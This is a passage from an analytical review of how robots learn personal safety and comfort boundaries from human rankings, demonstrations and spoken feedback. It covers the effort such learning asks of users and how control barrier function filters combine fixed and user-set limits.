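After 30 gaits, the researchers used the last 10 to test the predictions. Most predicted grades were within one step of the user's grade. With only four grades, that isn't a demanding test, since a prediction of "neutral" is within one step of everything except "very bad". The researchers also left out gaits that they expected to be very bad, to spare the users. This was right, but it meant that the test could catch bad gaits that the software had wrongly accepted but not good gaits that it had wrongly excluded, so the boundary could be much too cautious without anyone noticing.

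All three users disliked gaits at the lowest settings of both pelvis angles, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Li, Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the grades were noisy. They expect grades to be less reliable than comparisons, because grading consistently requires the user to remember every earlier gait, while a comparison involves only the last two. If so, the method relies on the less reliable kind of answer to locate the boundary. It still needs testing with people who are paralysed, whose judgements may differ.

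### Sorting demonstrations by how bad they are

Grades put behaviours in order but don't show how much worse one is than another. Scraping a table and hitting a person may both be graded "unsafe", but a robot that has to risk one of them should treat them very differently. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) addresses this with a method called PBICRL.

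One ranking method starts with demonstrations sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. It treats every demonstration in a better group as preferred to every demonstration in a worse one. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, 180 sorting decisions produce 10,800 comparisons.

The score of a demonstration is its average reward per time step. The reward consists of a known task reward plus unknown penalties for certain features, such as being in a particular area. Each feature has a penalty weight and a switch that says whether it carries a penalty at all. If A comes from a better group than B, the probability of that comparison is:

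P(A over B) = e^(βa − m) / (e^(βa − m) + e^(βb))

Here β describes how consistent the answers are, and m is a margin between the two groups. With β = 1 and no margin, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%. With a margin of 2.9, the same lead gives 13%, and A needs a lead of 3.9 to reach 73%. A larger margin therefore pushes the fitted scores of the two groups further apart. The likelihood of the whole sorting is the product of these probabilities over all comparisons.

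To find the penalties, the software takes a random walk through the possible answers:

1. It starts with random switches and weights.
2. It picks one feature at random and either flips its switch or changes its weight slightly.
3. It calculates how likely the sorting would be with the new values.
4. If the likelihood is at least as high as before, it keeps the change. If the likelihood is lower, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, so that it doesn't get stuck.
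5. After many repetitions, it returns the most probable switches and weights.

In the simplest test, a simulated point moved towards a goal past two areas with penalties of 10 and 100. With all margins at zero, PBICRL identified the two penalised features but didn't fully capture how much worse the second area was. The estimates came significantly closer to the true penalties when the researchers specified that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones.

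An older method without switches also penalized two harmless features. One was "the goal hasn't been reached yet", which is true for almost all of every demonstration. Penalizing it lowers every score by nearly the same amount, so comparisons can't reveal the mistake. The missing zero point therefore probably explains part of the error, even though the task reward was known.

PBICRL can also find where a boundary lies if it is given the boundary's general form. In simulation, one running robot incurred a penalty past position 8 on its track, and another past position 10. From 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, PBICRL located these points with typical errors of about 0.3 and 0.4. An earlier method, which had 200 good demonstrations and no bad ones, was off by about 8 and 10. As with SECURE, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bad demonstrations from that of the algorithm.

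As far as the paper reports, no person sorted the demonstrations in these experiments. Trained policies produced them, and the researchers calculated the factor of four from the true rewards. A real user might struggle to supply that factor. The penalties differ by a factor of ten, but the margins compare average rewards over whole runs, which also depend on how long each run spent in each area. A user who correctly said that the second area was ten times as bad would therefore have given the wrong margin.

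Like ReQueST's single score, the result is a penalty that a robot will accept if avoiding it would lose more points. In the first test, each time step lost the robot 1 point, so it would score higher by spending one step in the milder area than by taking a detour of more than roughly ten extra steps. That trade-off may be fine when the risk is scraping a table, but when the risk is hitting a person, an engineer should turn the penalised area into a failure set and give it to a safety filter.

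### Right order, wrong average

Li, Ruan and Geng argue that the standard Bradley–Terry model is badly suited to learning safety limits, even when safety labels supply the zero point. They consider robots that must keep their average cost below a limit. In one simulated task, each collision adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is an average of 20 per episode. This average depends heavily on the worst episodes, whose costs can be very high because a robot that has just hit something is often in a position to hit something else.

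Suppose nine episodes each have a safety cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which is over the limit of 20. If the learned model estimates the tenth episode's cost at only 40, it still ranks every episode correctly and labels the tenth as unsafe, but the average falls to 13 and the robot appears to be well within its limit. According to Li, Ruan and Geng, the standard model tends to make this mistake because it spreads its estimates fairly evenly around the middle, while the true costs have a long tail of very bad episodes.

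Their remedy is a "dead zone" of width δ above the limit. The standard training rule pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe run above the limit, and the new rule pushes it above the limit plus δ. This is Papadimitriou and Brown's margin applied to the comparison between an unsafe run and the imaginary run at the limit. The researchers also reward the model for spreading out its estimates, and they adjust δ during training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labels.

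They compared the two versions on three simulated navigation tasks, along with a robot that had access to the true costs:

| Task | Limit | True costs known | Standard model | With dead zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard model, robots exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. With the dead zone, they stayed just under it but earned somewhat lower rewards, most clearly in the pushing task (3.2 against 4.1). An engineer who checked only label accuracy would have missed the standard model's violations, because it classified runs about as well as the dead-zone version. On the button task it was right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the dead-zone version, yet its robot exceeded the limit by 27%.

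The dead zone has to be the right width. A width of 0.1 hardly helped, and a width of 2 made the robot too cautious. The researchers prove that the dead zone raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, but that doesn't necessarily make the estimates correct. In these tasks, a program answered all 20,000 queries from the true costs without error. Li, Ruan and Geng acknowledge that their method assumes error-free answers, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work if a person answered the queries.

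I think the criticism is correct but applies only to a robot with a budget for harm, where the size of each violation affects the average. A safety filter that must keep the arm off a person's skin only has to determine which side of the boundary a state is on, and underestimating the worst collisions wouldn't move that boundary. Budgets make more sense for discomfort, since a person might accept a few close passes a day but not fifty.

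### The danger of asking

Somebody has to experience the 0.2 m pass, or at least see it, to judge it worse than the 0.5 m pass. The query can therefore expose people to the behaviour the robot is supposed to learn to avoid.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends that software choose its queries only from outside the region of avoidance. But the software has to learn where that region is, partly from people who have just tried a very bad gait. ROIAL picks its first gait at random. Before the first query, an engineer can rule out any gait that might cause injury, so that the worst a person can experience is discomfort.

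Cosner and colleagues did three quarters of their runs in simulation, where there is no physical danger. The user's preferred settings then changed in the laboratory and again on grass. The simulation may have been misleading, but the settings could also have changed because the surroundings were different or because the software had more answers to work with.

Video is probably good enough for judging some hazards. The contractor in Rahtz and colleagues' study could tell from short clips whether an agent was about to fall off an edge, and most people could tell from a clip whether a cup would hit someone. But nobody can tell from a clip whether an exoskeleton's gait feels unsafe to the person wearing it. The coffee arm is somewhere in between. A screen hides the arm's real size and noise, and viewers know it can't touch them, so I expect people to accept closer passes on video than at their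 own desks. Neither Cosner and colleagues nor Li, Tucker and colleagues had people judge the same motions both on screen and in person, so their studies don't show how large this effect is.

It therefore seems sensible to use video or simulation for questions about harm, and to ask about comfort in person with the standard safety filter on. A person should never face a 0.2 m pass at 1 m/s, because the arm couldn't stop in time. They could safely experience the same pass at 0.5 m/s, though it may feel different at that speed.

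The order of the queries can reduce exposure further. If the arm starts with the 0.9 m pass and comes a little closer each time, the person can say "stop" at the first pass they dislike, much as Gao and colleagues' participants did with the humanoid. The person then experiences only one unpleasant pass, and their "stop" marks the zero point between acceptable and unpleasant passes, which rankings lack.

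## How much effort do ranking queries ask of people, and what reduces it?

The user in Cosner and colleagues' study went through 120 runs of a four-legged robot to choose four numbers for its safety filter. Few people would do that to set up a robot that serves coffee. Whether ranking is practical depends on how much effort each answer takes and how much the robot learns from it.

Researchers measure user burden by timing the session and counting the answers and mistakes. To capture effort that timing misses, many also use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Studies score it on different scales and some change the items, so scores are hard to compare across studies.

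### How much an answer can tell a robot

Twenty robot motions make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), participants compared vibrations instead of motions, and 40 comparisons took them 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average, or 19 seconds each. At that rate, comparing all 190 pairs would take an hour.

People don't have to compare every pair of motions if their answers are consistent. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the software can assume they would rank A above C. An efficient sorting method can put 20 motions in order this way with at most 62 comparisons.

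Sorting the motions into groups takes even fewer decisions. A person who puts 7 in a good group, 7 in a middle group and 6 in a bad group makes 20 placements. These imply 7 × 7 + 7 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 133 comparisons, the kind of input Papadimitriou and Brown's PBICRL uses. But the 133 comparisons contain much less information than 133 separate answers would. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three groups at most 1.6 bits, so 20 placements carry at most 32 bits. One careless placement also affects 13 or 14 comparisons.

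Each yes/no answer gives at most one bit, so finding a distance this way is slow. Suppose the coffee arm has to learn, to within 1 cm, where between 0 and 1 m a person's limit lies. It can ask "is this too close?" at 50 cm, then at 25 or 75 cm, halving the range each time. This takes seven answers, because six can distinguish only 64 possibilities and there are 100 centimetres to cover. The person could instead move their own arm towards the paused robot and stop at the limit, which shows the distance in one movement.

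Even seven questions is an optimistic estimate. The last few concern passes only a centimetre or two from the limit, where people can hardly judge reliably, and a wrong answer at 50 cm sends the search into the wrong half of the range. However, a person can't demonstrate a response gain by holding an arm next to a paused robot.

### Questions that people can answer

Software can save people effort by choosing informative questions, often the ones that would rule out the most possibilities. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains that such questions can be hard to answer. If the robot has learned only that a person wants a speed between 0 and 10 m/s, it may ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would eliminate half the range, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

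They also proved that a popular version of this approach, called volume removal, gives its highest score to a question that shows the same motion twice. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the software's search usually returned a different question.

Their replacement, information gain, takes the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtracts the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that someone wants the cup close and that they want it far away. Suppose also that, between 20 and 80 cm, people pick the distance that suits them 95% of the time. The calculation is then:

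| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 cm or 51 cm? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 20 cm or 80 cm? | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving and throwing an object, and with 12 people who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind in a mixed order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

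The same calculation shows when the software should stop, which is when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify the effort of answering it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a longer series of questions would not do better. But someone must first decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the person's time.

More recent work keeps information gain and improves the supply of questions. If a laptop sits in a far corner of the desk, no two sensible paths differ in how close they pass to it, so no comparison can show whether the person minds. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let the software imagine other layouts. It works as follows:

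1. The software draws several guesses about what the person cares about, as different from one another as possible.
2. It plans the best path under each guess.
3. It finds the pair of paths with the highest information gain.
4. It repeats this for other layouts and shows the person the best pair it has found.

The researchers had 25 people answer six questions per task with this method and with each of two others. One used random paths in random layouts, and the other used paths based on the robot's current best guess. The tasks were to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics and to deliver food without crossing asphalt roads. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned scores and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. The medians were:

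| Measure | CRED | Random paths and layouts | Current best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All the differences in accuracy were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random paths in the coffee task. The results support Bıyık and colleagues' view that a question can be both informative and easy.

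Six answers were enough in the coffee task partly because the robot had only four weights to learn, for features the researchers had chosen. The researchers also told participants which preference to express, so the study shows that people can apply a stated rule in six answers. That is probably easier than working out how close is too close for them. The correlation also stays the same if a constant is added to every score, so even a correlation of 1 wouldn't establish where a safety boundary lies.

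### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration contains far more information than a one-bit answer to a comparison, so it makes sense to start with a demonstration and use comparisons for the details. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) proposed this combination, called DemPref. The demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of what the person wants, which narrows the range of questions worth asking.

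*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) measured the saving in simulation. Without a demonstration, it took 20 to 35 comparisons to learn as much as one demonstration and 10 comparisons had taught the robot:

| Simulated task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons without a demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
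| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

A program supplied these demonstrations, and more of them didn't always help. On the arm task, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations there. Poor demonstrations push the robot's estimate strongly toward a wrong answer, and the robot must then use some of its questions to correct it.

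Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. With one system, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With the second, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better with the second system, and significantly more of them wanted to use that system again. Some of the robots trained on demonstrations alone learned to avoid the block so strongly that they didn't reach for the goal when the block was nearer.

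Many participants struggled with the keyboard, so it's surprising that they didn't rate the combination as significantly easier. One likely reason is that the software took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, which adds up to about 11 minutes of waiting over 15 questions. Measuring effort by the number of answers would leave out this wait. The system also chose its questions by volume removal, and one participant complained that it was hard to tell what the questions were about.

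### Asking which feature mattered

If someone prefers one pass of the coffee arm to another, the reason may be its distance, its speed or the tilt of the cup. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had the robot ask after each comparison which feature was most responsible for the person's choice.

Ten drivers trained one simulated car with 20 ordinary comparisons and another with 20 that included the extra question. They then compared the two cars in ten new traffic scenes and chose the one trained with the extra question 74% of the time. That car had learned from up to twice as many answers, so the comparison isn't quite like-for-like. Participants found the extra questions useful and didn't seem to mind the work.

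The extra question may also make people more careful. Estimates from a pilot test imply that, when two options' scores differ by 0.5, people would choose the higher-scoring one 69% of the time with ordinary comparisons and 94% of the time with the extra question. But the software selected different pairs for the two methods. With the extra question, it tended to select pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier to compare anyway.

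Participants could also answer "I don't know" to the question about features. In simulation, letting people skip questions they were unsure about improved learning. To the researchers' surprise, learning got much worse when the software tried to predict which questions people would skip and chose its questions accordingly.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, combine both ideas, a demonstration first and then attention to particular features, but here the robot names the feature. Someone who shows an arm how to carry coffee may steer carefully round a laptop and forget how close the mug comes to a person. DemPref would take the careless part of the demonstration as evidence of what they want. The new method first sorts the features into three kinds:

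- For features that the person attended to, such as the laptop, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For features that they neglected, such as the distance to the person, it discards what it learned and starts afresh.
- For features that have nothing to do with the task, such as a nearby apple, it assumes a weight near zero.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about those features. The robot also tells the person which feature to focus on. In simulation, sorting the demonstrations alone improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions, compared with using information gain on unsorted demonstrations.

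Twelve people tried four versions of the system: with neither the sorting nor the explanation, with each alone, and with both. Each addition significantly improved what the robot learned from ten questions, and the two worked best together. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, while the sorting had no effect on workload. The researchers gave the software the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how much an incorrect list would worsen the results.

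An explanation can also narrow a person's attention too much. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the results improved over the first few questions and then declined. Someone who looks only at the distance to the person doesn't show the robot how to weigh it against the distance to the laptop. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the features. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions.

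### Speaking instead of comparing

These remedies still require people to watch and judge a series of motions, which can exhaust someone with a severe motor impairment. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) let people give feedback in their own words, which a language model turns into settings.

The ten participants were adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms, from causes such as a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Their average age was 45. They watched videos of a mobile robot that fetched things in a kitchen and brought them to the user. The settings were the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it announced what it was doing. Each participant used three methods, in an order that varied from person to person:

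| Method | What participants did | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free comments | watched the task in stages and spoke or typed their reactions | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | chose between pairs, with 153 pairs in all | stopped at 30 min |

Participants finished about 41 comparisons in the 30 minutes, at roughly 44 seconds each. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* made almost the same number of comparisons in less than half the time and rated their workload at 3.7 out of 20. The number of answers is therefore a poor measure of burden unless the study also reports how long each answer takes and who is answering.

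Participants reported a lower average workload for free comments than for comparisons on every item of the NASA-TLX. Free comments also scored lower than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand, although they took two minutes longer. They scored slightly higher than the questionnaire on effort and frustration, which the researchers attribute to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was very tired. The researchers call the reduction in workload significant but report no statistical test for it.

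The comparison method was also easy to beat because it asked about every pair. The total of 153 matches the number of pairs among 18 configurations. A person with consistent preferences could find their favourite in 17 comparisons, which would take about 12 minutes at 44 seconds each. Shankar and colleagues wanted every pair compared because preferences can be inconsistent. For example, a person may like fast robots and silent robots but be startled by a robot that is both. They argue that a method that actively chose its questions would still ask too many of these users, but they didn't test one.

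Turning a remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into settings takes four steps:

1. A language model receives the remark, the stage of the task and notes from an interview about the person's abilities. It classifies the remark using a standard framework from occupational therapy, which helps to separate a physical limitation from a need to feel safe.
2. The model writes rules with reasons, for instance a medium distance by default and a larger one when the robot approaches the side where the person feels uneasy.
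3. It converts the rules for each setting into a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in a value such as "slow".
4. The software repeats all this ten times, and a different language model picks the best-formed result. If none of the ten has a perfect score, the software stops and asks for human review.

The model in the last step checks only the form of each tree: whether every question tests one thing, whether its branches are distinct and whether every path ends in a permitted value. When the researchers deliberately damaged 360 sets of trees, it gave the right score about 97% of the time. But a well-formed tree that sends the robot quickly towards a frightened person would pass. Protection against collisions has to come from the robot's own limits, which this method does not change.

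Two experts therefore checked the content by tracing all 42 rules from the language model into the trees, and found no errors. Three occupational therapists then reviewed each participant's settings and, according to the researchers, found them safe and in line with what the participant had said. However, the supporting figure of 90% is the share of ratings on which all three therapists were within one point of each other on a five-point scale, so three low ratings would also have counted as agreement.

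Participants largely agreed that the settings suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. But they were judging a description of the robot's behaviour. The researchers never ran the settings on a robot or compared them with settings from the other two methods. The study is good evidence that people with paralysis find commenting less tiring than judging dozens of pairs, but it doesn't show that comments produce better settings. The questionnaire was even faster and may be all a household needs for three settings, although somebody has to rewrite it for every new robot or task. All the participants could speak or type, so commenting hasn't been tested with people who can do neither.

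### Demonstrations are work too

Demonstrations also take effort, and how much depends on how people give them. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching), steering it with a joystick, and steering it with hand gestures in front of a sensor. Eight people aged 24 to 40 gave 168 demonstrations on a board with a peg, a measuring probe and a cable. The robot replayed most of the recordings at least three times in the same scene, so the success rates measure the quality of the demonstrations, not what a robot could learn from them.

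| Measure | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a peg: success | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Using a probe: success | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Wrapping a cable: success | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Picking up a peg: time | 17 s | 26 s | 38 s |
| Using a probe: time | 20 s | 39 s | 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable: time | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |
| Mental demand (of 7) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
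| Frustration (of 7) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Guiding the arm by hand was the fastest and least frustrating method, and every participant called it the easiest. The joystick was best for the peg, which mostly needed a straight downward grasp. It was also the least physically demanding, at 1.6 out of 7, but people had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns and think about which button to press. Gestures worked less well when the sensor lost track of the hand, but two participants preferred them.

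About 4% of the demonstrations, or roughly seven, were unsafe to replay repeatedly, meaning that the robot could have damaged itself or the board. The figure doesn't cover injuries to people. A demonstration from a willing adult can thus contain something a robot shouldn't copy, and SECURE would learn it as safe because it treats everything in a task demonstration as safe.

The choice of device could also distort the boundary a robot infers from demonstrations. Joystick paths came in short segments, and gesture paths became messy when people tried to turn the gripper precisely. Constraint inference could wrongly classify either as a detour. Someone who can't push a robot arm may therefore spend two or three times as long on a demonstration and still give the robot less reliable evidence.

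### Who finds ranking easier?

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of their queries with that of an earlier group, who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm. There were 12 people in each group, and lower scores are better:

| NASA-TLX | Preference queries | Guiding the arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

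Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant, so there is little evidence here that ranking also reduces mental effort.

Ranking probably takes less effort than demonstrating for people who can watch and choose but can't comfortably move a robot arm, if the questions are few and arrive quickly. It also suits settings that nobody can act out, such as a response gain. For someone who moves freely and wants to set a distance, a demonstration is probably quicker, since Yang and colleagues' participants could show thousands of positions in under an hour. People who tire easily may do better with a short questionnaire or a spoken comment than with either method.

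None of these studies had the same people set the same safety boundary by both methods. Merker and colleagues compared separate groups, and they studied how to learn the way a person weighs several goals rather than where that person sets a safety boundary. Vanc and colleagues compared demonstrations only with other demonstrations. Researchers could test the two methods directly by having people set the coffee arm's minimum distance once by moving their own arm and once by answering questions. They could then compare the time, the workload and how far each result lies from the point where the person actually stops the coffee arm.

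If the real robot in such a test had a safety filter on, it would show people only behaviour that is already acceptable, so they would never see the unacceptable side of the boundary they are supposed to set. Merker and colleagues avoided this problem by showing all their queries in simulation.

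## How far can a user's boundary be relied on, and what should users be unable to change?

While a robot is learning a user's comfort boundary, it still needs a safety filter to protect that user. The filter can't take its limits from a boundary the user is still setting, so someone else has to supply them. How strict those limits need to be depends on how badly the user's boundary can fail.

### Failures behind a working filter

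Suppose the person at the desk has asked the coffee arm to stop 30 cm from their forearm. The arm moves at 1 m/s and brakes as late as the boundary allows, and the filter computes every command correctly. Three ordinary errors, added one after another, can still halve the distance:

| Error | Where the arm stops |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30 cm away |
| The camera places the forearm 3 cm too far from the arm | 27 cm |
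| The picture is also 0.1 s old, and the person was reaching towards the arm at 0.5 m/s | 22 cm |
| The arm also brakes at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | 16 cm |

In the last row, the filter's model of the arm's motion is wrong, perhaps because the mug is heavier than usual, and the arm needs 31 cm to stop instead of 25 cm. Someone who had asked for 15 cm would be left with 1 cm. An engineer can add 14 cm to every limit, but only after finding out how large each error can get. Large allowances can also keep a robot from doing its task. With worst-case margins, Cosner and colleagues' simulated robot stayed safe but failed to make progress.

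The person can also supply the wrong boundary. Someone who teaches the tilt limit with a half-full mug may accept an angle that spills a full one, and a better camera won't correct that mistake. Examples can also leave gaps. Participants in Xie and colleagues' study taught a drone the top edge of a gate but not the bottom one. People's wishes also change, so someone with a sore shoulder may want more room on Thursday than on Monday, but the robot will enforce Monday's boundary until somebody edits it.

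### What the proof covers

A control barrier function (CBF) filter provably keeps h from falling below 0 if the robot starts in the safe region, its motion model is accurate and some action always satisfies the CBF condition. The proof holds whether or not h matches what the person wants. For a robot with a taught boundary, "provably safe" therefore means only that the robot will stay on the side of the boundary that was labelled safe.

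A surgical arm enforces a misplaced boundary as firmly as a correct one, so separate evidence is needed to show that the boundary is in the right place. In Yang and colleagues' test with perfect labels, the learned network still accepted 4.1% of the unsafe states. *AnySafe*'s calibration covers its similarity score but not its steering.

### How little a clean record proves

If a robot violates the boundary with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

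p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 episodes, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same answer.

So even after ten clean cutting episodes, SECURE could still let the knife reach the person's arm in one cut out of four. All ten episodes without SECURE were dangerous, and the same calculation gives a true rate of dangerous episodes of at least 74%. SECURE is therefore a clear improvement, though the size of the remaining risk is uncertain.

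Even 300 episodes without a violation don't show that violations will be rare. A robot that serves coffee three times a day would take 100 days to complete that many episodes, and a violation rate of 1% would still mean about 11 violations a year.

The episodes also have to be independent, and 300 servings to one person at one desk provide little evidence about the next person. If twelve people each taught a boundary and all twelve boundaries worked, up to 22% of people could still end up with a boundary that fails. More servings per person wouldn't lower that figure. The count also restarts from zero whenever a user changes the boundary, so testing alone can't justify relying on a boundary that users can edit.

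### A fixed boundary around the user's

The usual answer, much like Prabhakar and Billard's proposal, is to put the user's boundary inside a fixed one from the maker or installer. With CBFs, the software can combine the two functions by taking the smaller value:

h = min(h_fixed, h_user)

This is at least 0 only where both functions are at least 0, so the robot may enter only states that both allow. If the fixed minimum distance is 10 cm, a user who asks for 40 cm gets 40 cm, and one who asks for 5 cm gets 10 cm. If the network representing the user's boundary wrongly classified every state as safe, the fixed limit would still apply. If it classified every state as unsafe, the robot could not do anything.

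The filter should check the permitted rate of fall for both functions, not only the one with the smaller value at the moment. The fixed function may be in metres while a network's output has no unit, so a user function that returns small numbers could cause the filter to ignore the fixed one until the arm has to brake at full force. The two boundaries should also rely on different sensors where possible, because if they share a camera that misplaces the person's forearm, both will be wrong.

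### Two good limits and no way out

Taking the smaller value guarantees that the robot respects both limits only if it can always find an action that satisfies both. Two limits that each work alone can leave the robot with no such action when combined.

Suppose the fixed limit on the coffee arm is the contact limit from earlier, h = d − v²/4, which assumes that the arm can brake at 2 m/s². Braking that hard tilts the surface of the coffee by about 11.5°, which is too much for a full cup. To prevent spills, the user adds a limit that restricts braking to 1 m/s², which tilts the coffee by about 6°. If this were the only limit, the arm could always meet it by braking gently.

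When the arm is 0.40 m from contact and moving at 1 m/s, the contact limit gives h = 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the arm is on the permitted side. With a response gain of 1 per second, it must brake at 2 − 2 × 0.15 = 1.7 m/s² or harder. The spill limit allows at most 1 m/s², so no action satisfies both limits.

The arm should never have been there at that speed, because it needs 0.50 m to stop with gentle braking. The engineer therefore has to recompute the contact limit as h = d − v²/2 whenever the user turns the spill limit on. More generally, the software should compute the unsafe set from all the failures and restrictions together, because combining separately computed boundaries can miss states from which the robot can't avoid all the failures at once. The maker also needs to rank the limits in advance, so that if something unexpected forces a choice, the arm spills the coffee rather than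 hitting the person.

People can create the same problem by moving. Suppose two people sit 1.2 m apart and each has asked the arm to stay 50 cm away. That leaves the arm a 20 cm strip between them. If one of them leans in by 30 cm, the strip disappears, and moving away from one person brings the arm closer to the other. Stopping is probably the best action, but the arm will still violate somebody's comfort limit. The interface should therefore have warned both people that their settings left almost no room.

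### Whose boundary counts?

A powered wheelchair 64 cm wide has 8 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway. If the maker has fixed the minimum clearance at 15 cm, even a skilled user can't get through. Letting users increase the clearance but not reduce it doesn't help.

The maker should keep the default separate from the fixed limit. It can supply 15 cm as a starting value for the user's boundary and base the fixed limit on what the chair can physically do. If the chair brakes at 1 m/s² and its sensors are accurate to 3 cm, it needs 7.5 cm at 0.3 m/s and 53 cm at 1 m/s to avoid hitting the door frame, even if it swerves straight at it. A limit based on these distances lets the user pass through the doorway slowly. The fixed limit should be wider around other people than around furniture, because users may choose to risk scraping their own knuckles but not to risk injuring a pedestrian.

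Disagreements between users are harder to handle. Suppose a patient wants the arm to bring a cup within 20 cm so that they can drink without help, while their carer thinks 50 cm is safer. If the software takes the smaller value of their two functions, the arm stays 50 cm away and the patient can't reach the cup. Under that rule, the most cautious person always decides for everybody. It would be fairer to apply each person's comfort limit only around their own body.

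The carer may, however, know something about the hazard, such as that the patient's arm jerks without warning. A therapist or engineer should add this to the fixed boundary as a wider margin for sudden movement, with a reason that the patient can read and dispute. Some patients can't weigh the risk themselves, and no way of combining functions can settle who may consent for them.

A visitor who has not set a boundary should get a cautious default. If the software leaves out the visitor's missing boundary function, only the fixed limit applies, and the arm may pass 10 cm from a stranger who never agreed to that distance. The host's setting is no better, because it reflects the host's experience with the arm. One model for this default is the set of boundaries that Gao and colleagues designed for a humanoid to suit 80% of people, though one visitor in five would still want more room. The robot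 should use the same default whenever it can't identify someone. This will sometimes inconvenience the host, but mistaking a visitor for the host would give the visitor the host's narrow margin.

### Preferences within fixed rules

A user's boundary is a prohibition, but many wishes are milder, such as preferring an early, gentle stop to a late, firm one. In *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues let passengers express such wishes without changing the rules. They give the example of a rolling stop at a stop sign, which some drivers prefer even though it is illegal.

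They write the traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as speed. Each rule gives a drive a score that is positive if the drive follows the rule and negative if it breaks it. Conditions joined by "and" get the lowest of their individual scores, just as the layered filter takes the smaller h. A condition that must "always" hold gets its lowest score over time, and one that must "eventually" hold gets its highest.

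The method multiplies the scores inside the formula by positive weights, which it learns from ranking queries. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a score's sign, so no choice of weights can make a drive that breaks the rules score higher than one that follows them.

The coffee arm shows how this works. Suppose it must always stay at least 0.5 m from the person and always move at less than 1 m/s. The score is the smaller of the two weighted margins:

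| Pass | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.25 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 m away at 0.4 m/s | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 m away at 0.9 m/s | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 m away at 0.3 m/s | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.025 |

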